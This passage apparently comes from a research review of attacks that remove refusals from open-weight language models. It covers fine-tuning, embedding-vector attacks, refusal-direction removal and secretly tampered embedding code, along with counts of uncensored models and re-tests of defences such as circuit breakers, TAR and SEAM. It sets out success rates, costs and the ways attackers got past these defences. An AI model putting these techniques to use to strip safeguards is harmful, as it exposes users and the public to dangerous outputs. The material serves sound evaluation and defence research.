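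The amount of training data also matters. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, Hossain and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples for LoRA from 64 to 3,000. The best score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7, with a similar loss of ability. A study that fine-tunes on little data may therefore underestimate what fine-tuning can do.

TamperBench's limit on lost ability puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because it rules out some of the configurations that produce the most compliant models. The limit therefore can't explain why fine-tuning came out ahead. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it from 10% to 20%, harmfulness rose further, most noticeably for the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Schwinn and colleagues set no such limit and didn't measure the fine-tuned model's ability on ordinary tasks, so their 88.8% may come from a model that had lost some of its ability.

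The evidence therefore favours fine-tuning for an attacker who wants one model that complies with most requests. It doesn't show how much less effective a well-tuned embedding attack would be, because none of the three studies tested both attacks with the same models, judge and number of trials.

### What fine-tuning does to ability

Fine-tuning can damage a model because it changes weights that the model also uses for ordinary tasks. In the most severe example in TamperBench, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Hossain and colleagues selected that run for harmfulness alone.

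In the earlier version of the benchmark, the score of a Llama-3-8B model with a defence against direction removal fell from 40% to 0% under the same kind of selection. Zero is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in the required form. The score alone is not enough to tell how much the model still knew.

An attacker can avoid losses on this scale. In TamperBench's main results, the tampered models kept at least 90% of their original MMLU-Pro accuracy and still reached high harmfulness scores. Nikolić and colleagues similarly measured a slight loss in mathematics after fine-tuning.

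Moderate losses of accuracy are common, however. Hossain and colleagues examined 48 combinations of six models and eight attacks in more detail, and in 28 of them MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least a tenth. Accuracy tended to fall more when harmfulness rose more, but the rank correlation was only −0.39, where −1 would mean that a larger rise in harmfulness always came with a larger loss of accuracy. An attacker who tries several configurations therefore has a reasonable chance of producing a model that is both compliant and capable.

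The MMLU-Pro limit is less informative about some of the abilities that matter most for misuse. After tampering, scores on a test of practical biology research skills did not correlate with MMLU-Pro scores. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity moved in the same direction as MMLU-Pro scores, but by less. A tampered model may therefore pass the limit despite losing some of its skill in biology, or fail it with that skill intact.

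A score near 59% on 560 questions also has a standard error of about two percentage points, while the limit allows a fall of about six. The earlier version used only 140 questions, so its standard error was about four points.

A less capable model can also appear more resistant to attack if developers look only at its overall StrongREJECT score. Under deliberate attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but they refused at similar rates, 12% and 10%. Most of the difference in scores came from the smaller model's less specific and less convincing answers.

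The same problem affects comparisons between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. After tampering, Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version both refused about 10% of requests, but the instruction-tuned one gave slightly better harmful answers. Hossain and colleagues suggest that its training in following instructions survived the attack. With Qwen3, they found instead that the post-trained models scored lower than the base models after tampering, partly because their answers were worse and partly because the smaller ones refused more often.

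Fine-tuning on harmful examples can even make a model more usable. Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from each of several models before and after a LoRA attack. The base version of Mistral-7B gave four incoherent answers before the attack and none afterwards. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused three of the ten requests before the attack, but replied directly to all ten afterwards. Ten answers per model is a small sample, and a direct reply isn't necessarily harmful.

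### What embedding attacks do to ability

The extra vectors in an embedding attack can make answers worse while they are in the input, and running a benchmark without them would not show this.

The best available check is Schwinn and colleagues' experiment on the Llama-2 model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The original Llama-2 answered 19 of 55 questions correctly (34.5%), the model trained to forget answered 2 (3.6%), and the best embedding attack raised this to 17 (30.9%).

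The recovery is less complete than it looks because the attack had many more chances than the original model. An answer counted as correct if it appeared at any of 100 iterations, in text decoded from any of the model's layers. When Schwinn and colleagues counted only the normal output from the last layer, the best result was 25.5%, or 14 questions. They also report in the preprint that attacks that produced the compliant opening averaged 9.7% correct answers per iteration, compared with the original model's 34.5% in a single attempt.

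Some of that shortfall may come from the training to forget, which could have damaged the knowledge itself, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the vectors. The vectors probably caused part of it, because accuracy fell as their number rose. With 20 vectors instead of one, the universal attack's best result dropped from 30.9% to 25.5%, and the individual attack's from 25.5% to 20%. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where having more numbers to adjust lets the optimiser produce the required opening without making the model more likely to answer the question correctly.

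## What access does each attack need, and what does the attacker end up with?

An embedding attack needs software that accepts raw vectors every time someone uses the attack. Fine-tuning and permanent direction removal need deeper access, but only once. For one attacker with a copy of the weights, the difference is mostly convenience, but it matters much more for what other people can obtain and run.

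### Six levels of access

At the lowest level of access, a user sends text to a model and gets text back. A provider's fine-tuning service also lets customers upload training examples and use the resulting model, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. Software that accepts raw vectors lets a user bypass the embedding table. Further kinds of access are reading activations, which are the vectors that pass between layers, and computing gradients with a backward pass. The highest level is writing weights, which means changing the model and saving the result.

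This order is only rough, since a fine-tuning service changes the weights for customers who can't see them or enter vectors. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets all six levels of access at once, but Casper and colleagues describe a range of releases between closed and open. In a split deployment, for example, some layers run on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. A user who holds only the first layers could enter raw vectors, but couldn't run a full backward pass without the server's help. That user might still be able to run the random-noise attack by Dubey and colleagues, which needs no gradients.

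The table separates the access an attacker needs to make each attack from the access anyone needs to use it.

| Attack | To make it | To use it | What the attacker has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level search (GCG) | Gradients | Text | A string of text |
| Embedding attack | Vector input and gradients | Vector input | A small set of vectors |
| Random noise on embeddings | Vector input | Vector input | Only the answers |
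| Direction removal at run time | Reading activations | Changing activations on every run | One direction |
| Permanent direction removal | Reading activations and writing weights | Text | An altered model |
| Fine-tuning on one's own copy | Gradients and writing weights | Text | An altered model |
| Fine-tuning through a provider | Uploading examples | Text | A customised model on the provider's servers |

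Direction removal has two rows because an attacker can apply it during each run or write it into the weights. Kuo and colleagues point out that people with the weights can combine attacks and search over them in ways that a closed service doesn't allow.

Fine-tuning through a provider is the only attack in the table that changes the weights of a closed model. Qi and colleagues and Murphy and colleagues both used such services. Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem. The attacker is in a weaker position than with an open-weight model because the provider can monitor and withdraw the customised model, and the attacker has no copy of it.

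### A set of vectors or a whole model

Twenty attack vectors for Llama-2-7B take up about 160 kilobytes at two bytes per number, while the model takes up 13.5 gigabytes, so the vectors are easy to send to someone else. To use them, the recipient needs the right model and software that can insert vectors into its input. Vectors from an individual attack work on only one request. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that individual attacks suit someone with a fixed list of requests, such as an operator producing toxic text in bulk.

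An altered model is a much larger file, but it runs in the same software as the original. Permanent direction removal changes the values in the weight matrices and leaves their shapes as they were. A LoRA addition can also become part of the model, because

Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

so the attacker can add BA to W once and save the sum as an ordinary matrix. Whoever downloads the result types a request and reads the answer, without needing to know how anyone removed the refusals.

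### How closely the model has to match

An embedding attack can't carry over to a model whose embeddings have a different length, because the vectors don't fit. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why it usually fails even when the lengths match. Their simplified model turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and then into an output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

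They build a second model that rotates the internal vector φ(x) to Q⁻¹φ(x) and replaces w with Qᵀw to compensate. The two models give the same output for every input, so any attack written as text affects them equally. But adding a vector δ to the internal vector changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. For example, if w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, the first output changes by 1 and the second by 0.

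With many dimensions, a random rotation nearly always destroys the attack. For the most effective δ of a given length, the size of the effect on the second model, as a fraction of the effect on the first, averages about

√(2 / (πH))

where H is the number of dimensions. At 4,096 dimensions this is 1.2%, and the small remaining effect is as likely to work against the attacker as for them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

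Their experiments on language models mostly match the mathematics. They fitted 80 universal vectors to one model at a time and tried them on other models with the same embedding length, repeating each attack with five random starts. The vectors mostly failed to make the other models' answers more harmful.

Closely related models were the exception. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters on three datasets, for up to 800 steps, and saved copies along the way. Vectors fitted to one of the 13 resulting models consistently worked on others, and many worked as well there as on the model they were fitted to. The related models' activations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models that different developers built independently.

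An embedding attack therefore doesn't require exactly the same weights. Vectors made for a popular model may work on many of its published, lightly fine-tuned versions, and a developer can't rely on a small update to stop them. Fine-tuning on a safety-training dataset, one of the three tested, didn't prevent the transfer. It is unclear how much fine-tuning would break the attack, because the longest run was 800 steps. The attacks also varied a good deal in strength between random starts, which Gupta and colleagues say limits their conclusions about language models.

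### From vectors back to text

Most closed models accept only text, and rounding an embedding attack's vectors to the nearest real tokens doesn't produce a working text attack. Schwinn and colleagues instead used an embedding attack to make a Llama-2 model write text attacks, which succeeded for 43.6% of new requests.

The attacked model wrote 200 texts for each of those requests. If a request counted as broken when any one of the 200 worked, a 0.3% chance of success per text would be enough to produce the 43.6%, assuming independent attempts and equally difficult requests. Someone sending hundreds of failed attacks to a monitored service would also risk losing their account.

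Schwinn and colleagues suggest that this method could work on closed models, but they don't name the model on which they tested the texts, so the 43.6% isn't evidence that it does. The method also doesn't require embedding attacks, since a fine-tuned model or one with its refusal direction removed could presumably write such texts too.

Attacks that are text from the start transfer better to other models. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a GCG attack fitted to an open model raised a harmfulness score by around 24% on four closed models from 2023. In their own tests on 16 models that accept both images and text, they fitted strings to two models at a time and tried them on the other 14. A single string's success rate ranged from 0% on some models to 100% on others, and tended to be higher on models that shared a language model with those it was fitted to. An attacker targeting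 a closed model therefore has more reason to search for text than for vectors, even though searching for text takes much longer.

### Altered models in circulation

In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Stokel-Walker doesn't explain who counted them, and the tags are better evidence of what the uploaders intended than of how well the removal worked.

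10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a more detailed count for January 2024 to March 2026. It identifies 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies. Other people made most of the copies so that the models would run on ordinary computers. A language model sorted the candidates, and 10a Labs didn't measure how often it was wrong.

A third count uses a broader definition of "uncensored" that includes base models that never had safeguards. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced which models and datasets other models came from and identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. They checked a random sample of 84, and all of them fitted the definition. The most downloaded model in the study, with over 19 million downloads, is one of these base models, so the download figures don't measure demand for altered models. The three counts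 can't show a trend because each measures something different.

The 10a Labs figures show growth within a single dataset. Until November 2025, making an altered model took some knowledge of how language models work internally, and people published about 89 originals a month. Then a tool automated the process, and the average rose to about 338 a month. The number of people or groups making such models grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055. People who use ready-made altered models already didn't have to do this work, and with automation many makers no longer have to either.

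Copying makes the models hard to withdraw. Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, spread over separate accounts and sites, and these stay available if the original disappears. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models in their count had also spread to five other platforms. Copying is more concentrated than production, though, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies, while 61% of producers had published only one model. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its work still circulate.

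Ease of use seems to affect demand more than the number of models does. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects built to run on altered models and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the automated tool appeared and coincided with easier ways to install models. The timing doesn't prove the cause, but it is consistent with many users wanting a model that works without technical effort. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from making the results available to everyone.

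The published models vary in how fully they comply. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic researchers removed the safety restrictions from a recent open-weight model, which then complied with every harmful request in their test. In a separate test, the same model wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts.

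Embedding attacks leave no altered model to upload, so these counts can't measure how often people use them privately.

### Tampered embedding layers in shared files

In the attacks described so far, the person who removes the refusals or downloads the altered model knows what it does. Two papers from 2025 consider a different threat, in which an attacker publishes a model that looks safe but has tampered embeddings.

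*Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied code that an attacker ships with a model. When the code detects certain harmful requests, it slightly changes the vectors from the embedding table, and the layers above then fail to trigger a refusal. The weights and the user's text stay the same. Because the attacker prepares the changes in advance, the person running the model doesn't have to optimise anything or know that the code is there.

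In tests on six models with 150 harmful requests, the method averaged a success rate of 96.43%. This rate is cumulative, because Yuan and colleagues tried different changes until one worked or the search ran out. They needed about 42 tries per request on average, and 167 on a Gemma model. They also sampled the answers randomly, so some requests might have succeeded through repetition alone. The 2024 embedding attack averaged 57% in the same tests. On Llama-2-7B, it produced the compliant opening for nearly every request, but only 74% of the full answers counted as harmful.

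In *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) weakened the parts of the embeddings that they associated with harmful content. The attack required no fine-tuning and succeeded for an average of 88.61% of requests across five models. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.77% on a test of general knowledge and 5.63% on a test of truthfulness, so a buyer or operator who checked only ordinary performance might not notice the tampering.

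A person who wants harmful answers gains little from a secretly tampered model, because openly altered ones are easy to find. The greater risk is to organisations that have tested the original model, found it safe, and unknowingly offer a tampered version to the public, because their users could get harmful answers from it.

Yuan and colleagues warn that the security scans on model-sharing platforms often miss this kind of tampering. Comparing the weights with the developer's original wouldn't reveal it, because the attack leaves the weights unchanged. Comparing every file, including the code, should reveal a difference, but only if the operator has a trusted original. Yuan and colleagues recommend checking the integrity of the embeddings themselves.

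A tampered file also has to reach its victims. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a malicious maintainer, a hijacked publishing account and interception between a download site and the user as possible routes for tampered weights. Tampered code could travel the same way. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models are often modified and republished several times, sometimes in different countries, which gives a bad actor more opportunities and makes it harder to establish who was responsible.

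## Can a model be trained to resist these attacks?

A developer can't intervene once an open-weight model is released, so any protection has to be in the weights by then. Most defences simulate an attack during training and teach the model to refuse in spite of it. These defences have made models much harder to jailbreak with text, and a few make fine-tuning or direction removal less effective. But outside researchers have tested some of them closely, and none kept a model refusing reliably once the attacker had the weights and could vary the attack. Several also made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

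### Training on altered embeddings

Adversarial training attacks a model repeatedly during training and adjusts the weights so that it still refuses. Mazeika and colleagues did this with the word-level attack GCG, in a method called R2D2, but GCG needs so much computation that they could refresh the attacks only now and then. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced GCG with a form of embedding attack. For a harmful request with embeddings e, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ, the simulated attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

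log p_θ(ŷ | e + δ), with no token's vector moving further than ε

Training then adjusts the weights θ to minimise

− log p_θ(y | e + δ) + log p_θ(ŷ | e + δ) − log p_θ(u | e_u)

The first term falls when the refusal becomes more likely under attack, and the second falls when the harmful answer becomes less likely. The third applies to ordinary answers u to harmless requests e_u. Mazeika and colleagues had found that a model trained without such a term refuses everything.

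This method is called CAT. A variant, CAPO, drops the harmless examples and compares the model with its original version p_0 instead. It computes a margin

m = log [p_θ(y | e + δ) / p_0(y | e)] − log [p_θ(ŷ | e + δ) / p_0(ŷ | e)]

and minimises (m − 1/(2β))². The loss is lowest when m equals 1/(2β), so training stops widening the margin there. At β = 0.25 the target is 2, and at β = 0.1 it is 5. As one would expect, Xhonneux and colleagues found that smaller values of β made models more robust and less useful.

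Each simulated attack in CAPO training took 10 forward and 10 backward passes, compared with 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes in R2D2. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used about 299 times as many passes as CAPO.

Both methods made text attacks less successful on models of two to seven billion parameters. PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 40% of requests against a model trained with R2D2 and on 10% against a similar model trained with CAT. PAIR still often succeeded against two other models trained with CAT. A Phi-3 model trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main test, but the test had only 40 requests, so the true success rate could be as high as about 7%. Fine-tuning a Gemma model in the same way but without the simulated attacks did not make it more resistant, which suggests that training against those attacks causes the improvement.

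Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained models, including their own, refused requests phrased as orders even when they were harmless, and complied with polite requests even when they were harmful. The requests in the training data were mostly orders, so the models had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence. Common benchmarks can miss this problem because testers usually run them without the formatting that marks a conversation. The R2D2 model looked useful on such benchmarks but refused many harmless requests in conversation.

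For open weights, the main weakness is the limit ε, which let each token's vector move by only 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length during training. Someone attacking their own copy of the model has no such limit and can also add new vectors. The main tests used text attacks, so they don't show how well the models would resist an unrestricted embedding attack.

Later work has mostly pursued the same goal of resisting text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simplified attention model to offer a mathematical explanation of why training on altered embeddings helps against altered words. It too assumes a limit on how much the embeddings are altered. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that improves on CAT and CAPO by adding some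 word-level attacks to the training, with a similar running time.

Training on embedding attacks doesn't always work better than training on fixed text. *SecPO* (2026) reports six attempts to add embedding attacks to preference training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The injected instructions succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time after these attempts, compared with 1.8% after the same training on fixed text. These results are for prompt injection, which is a different problem from refusal.

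### Training on altered activations

The same idea works deeper in the model. In latent adversarial training, the simulated attacker changes the activations between layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version. If a stands for the activations that a request produces at some layer, and g for the layers above it, the attacker chooses δ to minimise

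L(g(a + δ), harmful answer), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and training adjusts the weights to minimise

L(g(a + δ), refusal)

where L is the usual loss for producing a given answer. In practice they altered four layers at once, each with its own limit, and trained on harmless conversations or penalised changes in the model's behaviour on them, to preserve its other abilities. Their reasoning was that activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so training there might reach the mechanism behind a harmful answer.

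They combined this with altered embeddings and tested the result on Llama-3-8B. The table gives success rates as scored by StrongREJECT's automated grader.

| Attack | Original model | Extra refusal training | Refusal training with both kinds of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

Extra refusal training accounts for most of the improvement in the first two rows, and training against simulated attacks cut the remaining attack success rate by roughly half or more. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The success rates may be too high throughout, because Sheshadri and colleagues read the answers and estimate that in some cases most of the "successes" were false alarms. The researchers could still jailbreak the model by hand, with some difficulty.

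These tests didn't include fine-tuning aimed at refusals or an unrestricted embedding attack. TamperBench tested five defended models, including one with latent adversarial training, and all five became highly compliant under at least one form of tampering.

### Circuit breakers

Supplying a compliant opening works because ordinary safety training concentrates on the first few tokens of an answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to make the model fail later, while it is writing the harmful text itself. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and compared its activations, a_old, with those of the model in training, a_new:

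rerouting loss = max(0, cos(a_new, a_old)) on harmful text

retain loss = ‖a_new − a_old‖ on ordinary text

The first loss reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. If the original activation is (3, 4), a new activation of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96, while (4, −3) has a cosine of 0. At that point the model can no longer use its original internal state to continue the harmful answer, and its output tends to break down or turn into a refusal. The second loss keeps everything else in place. At step t of T, training minimises

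α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

so it starts with rerouting alone and ends with equal weight on both.

Zou and colleagues expected the method to work against attacks absent from its training, because it depends on the harmful text and not on how someone obtained it. Their results on Llama-3-8B supported this. The average attack success rate over ten conditions fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the rate for a supplied opening fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Even their embedding attack mostly failed. The model's score on a conversation test barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of ten.

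That last result did not hold up when re-tested. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, pointed out that attacks with no limit on the size of the change normally succeed 100% of the time in other fields, so a defence that seems to stop them is suspect. They changed the attack to use signed gradient steps and different starting vectors. They also generated 20 answers to each request during the attack, and counted the request as broken if any answer was harmful. The last row of the table comes from the later study by Schwinn and colleagues, who allowed 2,000 steps instead of their usual 200.

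| Embedding attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, no circuit breaker | 92.1% | 80.4% |
| Original attack, circuit breaker | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New steps and starting vectors | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |
| Universal attack on new requests, longer run | 97.5% | 96.25% |

The attack succeeded on about half of the requests after changing only the optimiser and the starting point. For the rest, the attacker had to read through several answers, which is easy for someone with their own copy of the model. Individual attacks in the later study again reached a cumulative success rate of 100%. The success rates for universal attacks were higher than the 91.6% that the same team reported for ordinary Llama-2, which has no such defence.

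The defence also did not make the attack expensive. Individual attacks took an average of 1.3 and 1.4 seconds per request against the two circuit-breaker models, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds against the undefended ones. A full run of 2,000 steps would take about four and a half minutes and cost 15 cents at the GPU speed and price assumed earlier.

Zou and colleagues described the embedding attack as an unrealistically strong threat. Schwinn and Geisler agree for closed models, since customers can't enter vectors, but the attack is an ordinary one to try on open-weight models. They also reached 100% success with the same method on three undefended models, so the weakness isn't specific to circuit breakers, and their re-test removes the evidence that circuit breakers were an exception.

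### Simulating a fine-tuning attack

Training against altered inputs gives no particular reason to expect resistance to altered weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore simulated fine-tuning attacks during training. Their method, TAR, minimises

λ₁ · L_TR(θ + Δ) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

where Δ is the change that a simulated attack makes to the weights θ, averaged over several kinds of attack. For refusals, L_TR is a preference loss, which is low if the model still prefers refusals to harmful answers after the attack. L_keep combines the ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty for activations that drift away from their original values.

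The exact gradient is difficult to compute because Δ depends on θ through 64 steps of fine-tuning, and the gradient would have to pass back through all of them. Tamirisa and colleagues approximate it by running the simulated attack, computing the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights, and applying that gradient to the weights from before the attack. The updated weights should give a model that is safe even after the attack.

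The choice of L_TR matters too. In parallel experiments on suppressing dangerous knowledge, they first tried raising the attacker's loss, but the simulated attacks failed for only a few steps and then quickly recovered. A different loss blocked the attacks from start to finish. A defence trained with the first loss would pass any test that stopped before the attack recovered.

The gain for refusals was modest. Averaged over five fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B, the success rate on HarmBench was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with only the model's standard refusal training. With circuit breakers it was 84.8%, worse than with no added defence. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten. Averaging over five attacks makes any defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker would keep the version of the model that worked best.

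### Making harmful training backfire

Another approach is to let the attack proceed but make it ruin the model. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduces such a method, called SEAM. Write g_h for the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b for the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. An attacker who takes a small step of size η against g_h changes the harmless loss by about

−η (g_h · g_b)

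In an ordinary model the two gradients often point in similar directions, so the dot product is positive and the harmless loss falls too. SEAM trains the model until they point in opposite directions. If g_h has length 2, g_b has length 3 and their cosine is −0.5, the dot product is −3, and each step raises the harmless loss by about 3η. In the form that Kuo and colleagues give, the training loss is

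cos(g_h, g_b) − log L_h + λ L_refuse

L_h is the loss on harmful answers, so the middle term pushes the model away from them, and fine-tuning must then change the model more to bring them back. L_refuse is the loss on refusals, and including it also helps keep the model stable.

The derivation suggests two ways an attacker could avoid the trap. One is to take large steps, because the derivation describes only small steps near the released weights. The other is to add harmless examples to the training data, so that the same run repairs the damage. When Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of 10% harmful and 90% harmless examples, the attack succeeded on 76.6% of requests without a defence and on 73.4% with SEAM. They don't separate the effect of the harmless examples, so the result is consistent with those examples repairing the damage but doesn't establish it.

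### Direction removal against TAR and SEAM

Direction removal takes no training steps, so it avoids the trap. It also differs from every attack that TAR simulates. Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of both defences on Llama-3.1-8B. They then ran the same search over 96 edits, which had broken 97% of HarmBench requests on the undefended model. As before, a request counts as broken if any of the 96 edited models answers it.

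| Requests | SEAM, no attack | SEAM, direction removed | TAR, no attack | TAR, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 2% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
| Second set | 0% | 96% | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 1% | 93% | 29% | 33% |

SEAM offered almost no protection on the last two sets. TAR seems to do much better, but its HarmBench row is odd. The defended model answered 29% of harmful requests with no attack, compared with 7% for the model Kuo and colleagues started from. The 33% figure is also doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper they give 77% for what they describe as the same search on the same model, and report that five randomly chosen edits broke 52%. A search over all 96 edits can't do worse than five of them, so 77% is more plausible.

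TAR's resistance also varied between model families. On models with one to two billion parameters, direction removal raised the success rate against TAR from 4% to 16% for Llama, from 1% to 26% for Qwen and from 5% to 76% for Gemma.

Some of the protection may come from damage to the model. TAR lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%, while SEAM lowered it to 63.0%. Kuo and colleagues suggest a more favourable explanation, which is that a model is better able to refuse if it can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. After the edit, the TAR model's activations separated the two more clearly than the SEAM model's did.

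### Training against direction removal

Kuo and colleagues then simulated direction removal inside training, in a method they call abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At intervals, it computes the refusal direction at every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. With θ̃ for the weights after that edit, it minimises

−γ₁ log(L_h(θ̃) + c) + γ₂ L_refuse(θ)

where c is a small constant. The first term falls when the edited model finds harmful answers less likely, and the second keeps the unedited model refusing. As in TAR, the gradient comes from the attacked weights and goes to the original ones.

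In the abstract, Kuo and colleagues put the gain at 10 to 20 percentage points across direction removal, supplied openings and the two combined. For direction removal alone their tables show more, between 16 and 44 points. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, with ART | Direction removal | Direction removal, with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 76.8% | 99% | 65% |
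| SEAM | 73.4% | 73.6% | 98% | 78% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 43.0% | 83% | 67% |

ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, and even with the best combination the model still answered 43% of harmful requests after one attack and 67% after the other. The fine-tuning attack was also mild, with nine harmless examples for every harmful one.

Kuo and colleagues used a different judge and a different portion of the same collection of requests, so the rates in this table aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Direction removal succeeded against TAR on 83% of requests here, but on 26% in the first row of the previous table. That 57-point gap between two measurements of nominally the same defence is larger than any benefit they report for ART.

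On a Gemma model with one billion parameters, ART raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. Adding ART to TAR lowered them from 13.5% to 5.0%, so its effect on these refusals depends on what else the developer has done to the model. Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first attempt and tested it only against their own form of direction removal. The stronger, refined edit in Young's comparison might get past it more easily.

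### Defended models in TamperBench

TamperBench is the broadest independent test. Hossain and colleagues attacked the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B using weights published by each defence's developers, so faulty re-implementation can't explain the failures. TAR did best, but its highest StrongREJECT score under any attack was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model.

Before any attack, however, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because 22% of its responses did not give a letter as the answer. When a language model marked the responses for content, the score rose to 0.24, still far below the others. Because StrongREJECT also gives poor answers lower scores, TAR's 0.12 probably partly reflects lost capability rather than resistance.

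A model trained with CRL, a method that extends circuit breakers, kept its MMLU-Pro score. After fine-tuning on harmless data, its average harmfulness was 0.26, against 0.35 for the undefended model. Under deliberate attacks, both models scored 0.85. CRL's benefit is therefore for developers who build on a model in good faith and don't want to lose its refusals by accident.

Hossain and colleagues also re-implemented seven defences and applied each to three models, using the settings from the original papers. None resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful:

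- Four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average score under deliberate attack within 0.04 of the undefended model's on the two models for which Hossain and colleagues give the comparison.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, which is no better than guessing, and harmfulness after the attacks still averaged at least 0.70.
- TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

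The collapse under CTRL may have come from the settings or the data rather than the method, since plain fine-tuning on the same mix of data did similar damage.

Settings from a paper may not suit a new model, and several of these methods were designed for weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues tested both points for Booster and a variant of TAR. They limited the attacker to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data, searched for the best settings for each defence, and then searched for the best attack on the tuned defence. Tuning helped against this weaker attacker. With Booster, the score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. In five of six cases, the tuned defence also did less harm to the model's ability. Against the full-strength attack, every version still scored at least 0.82.

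A limit of 2% harmful data is realistic for a fine-tuning service that screens uploads, but not for a person with the weights.

### Why reported resistance shrinks

Defences usually look stronger in the papers that introduce them than in independent tests. In a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, Casper and colleagues note that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences resist several hundred.

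In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes by studying two defences, TAR and RepNoise. They studied the version of TAR that suppresses knowledge about biological weapons, and left out the version for refusals partly because its reported benefit was marginal. RepNoise pushes the model's activations for harmful text towards random noise. Its inventors had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples.

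Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise with the published weights, code, data and settings. The only change they made was to shuffle the training examples. At two of the learning rates in the original paper, the worst of five shuffled runs left the defended model about as harmful as a model without the defence. The original result fell within the range of the new runs, and they reproduced it by turning off the shuffling, but it wasn't the worst case. The worst case matters because an attacker needs only one run to succeed. Repeated runs also broke TAR.

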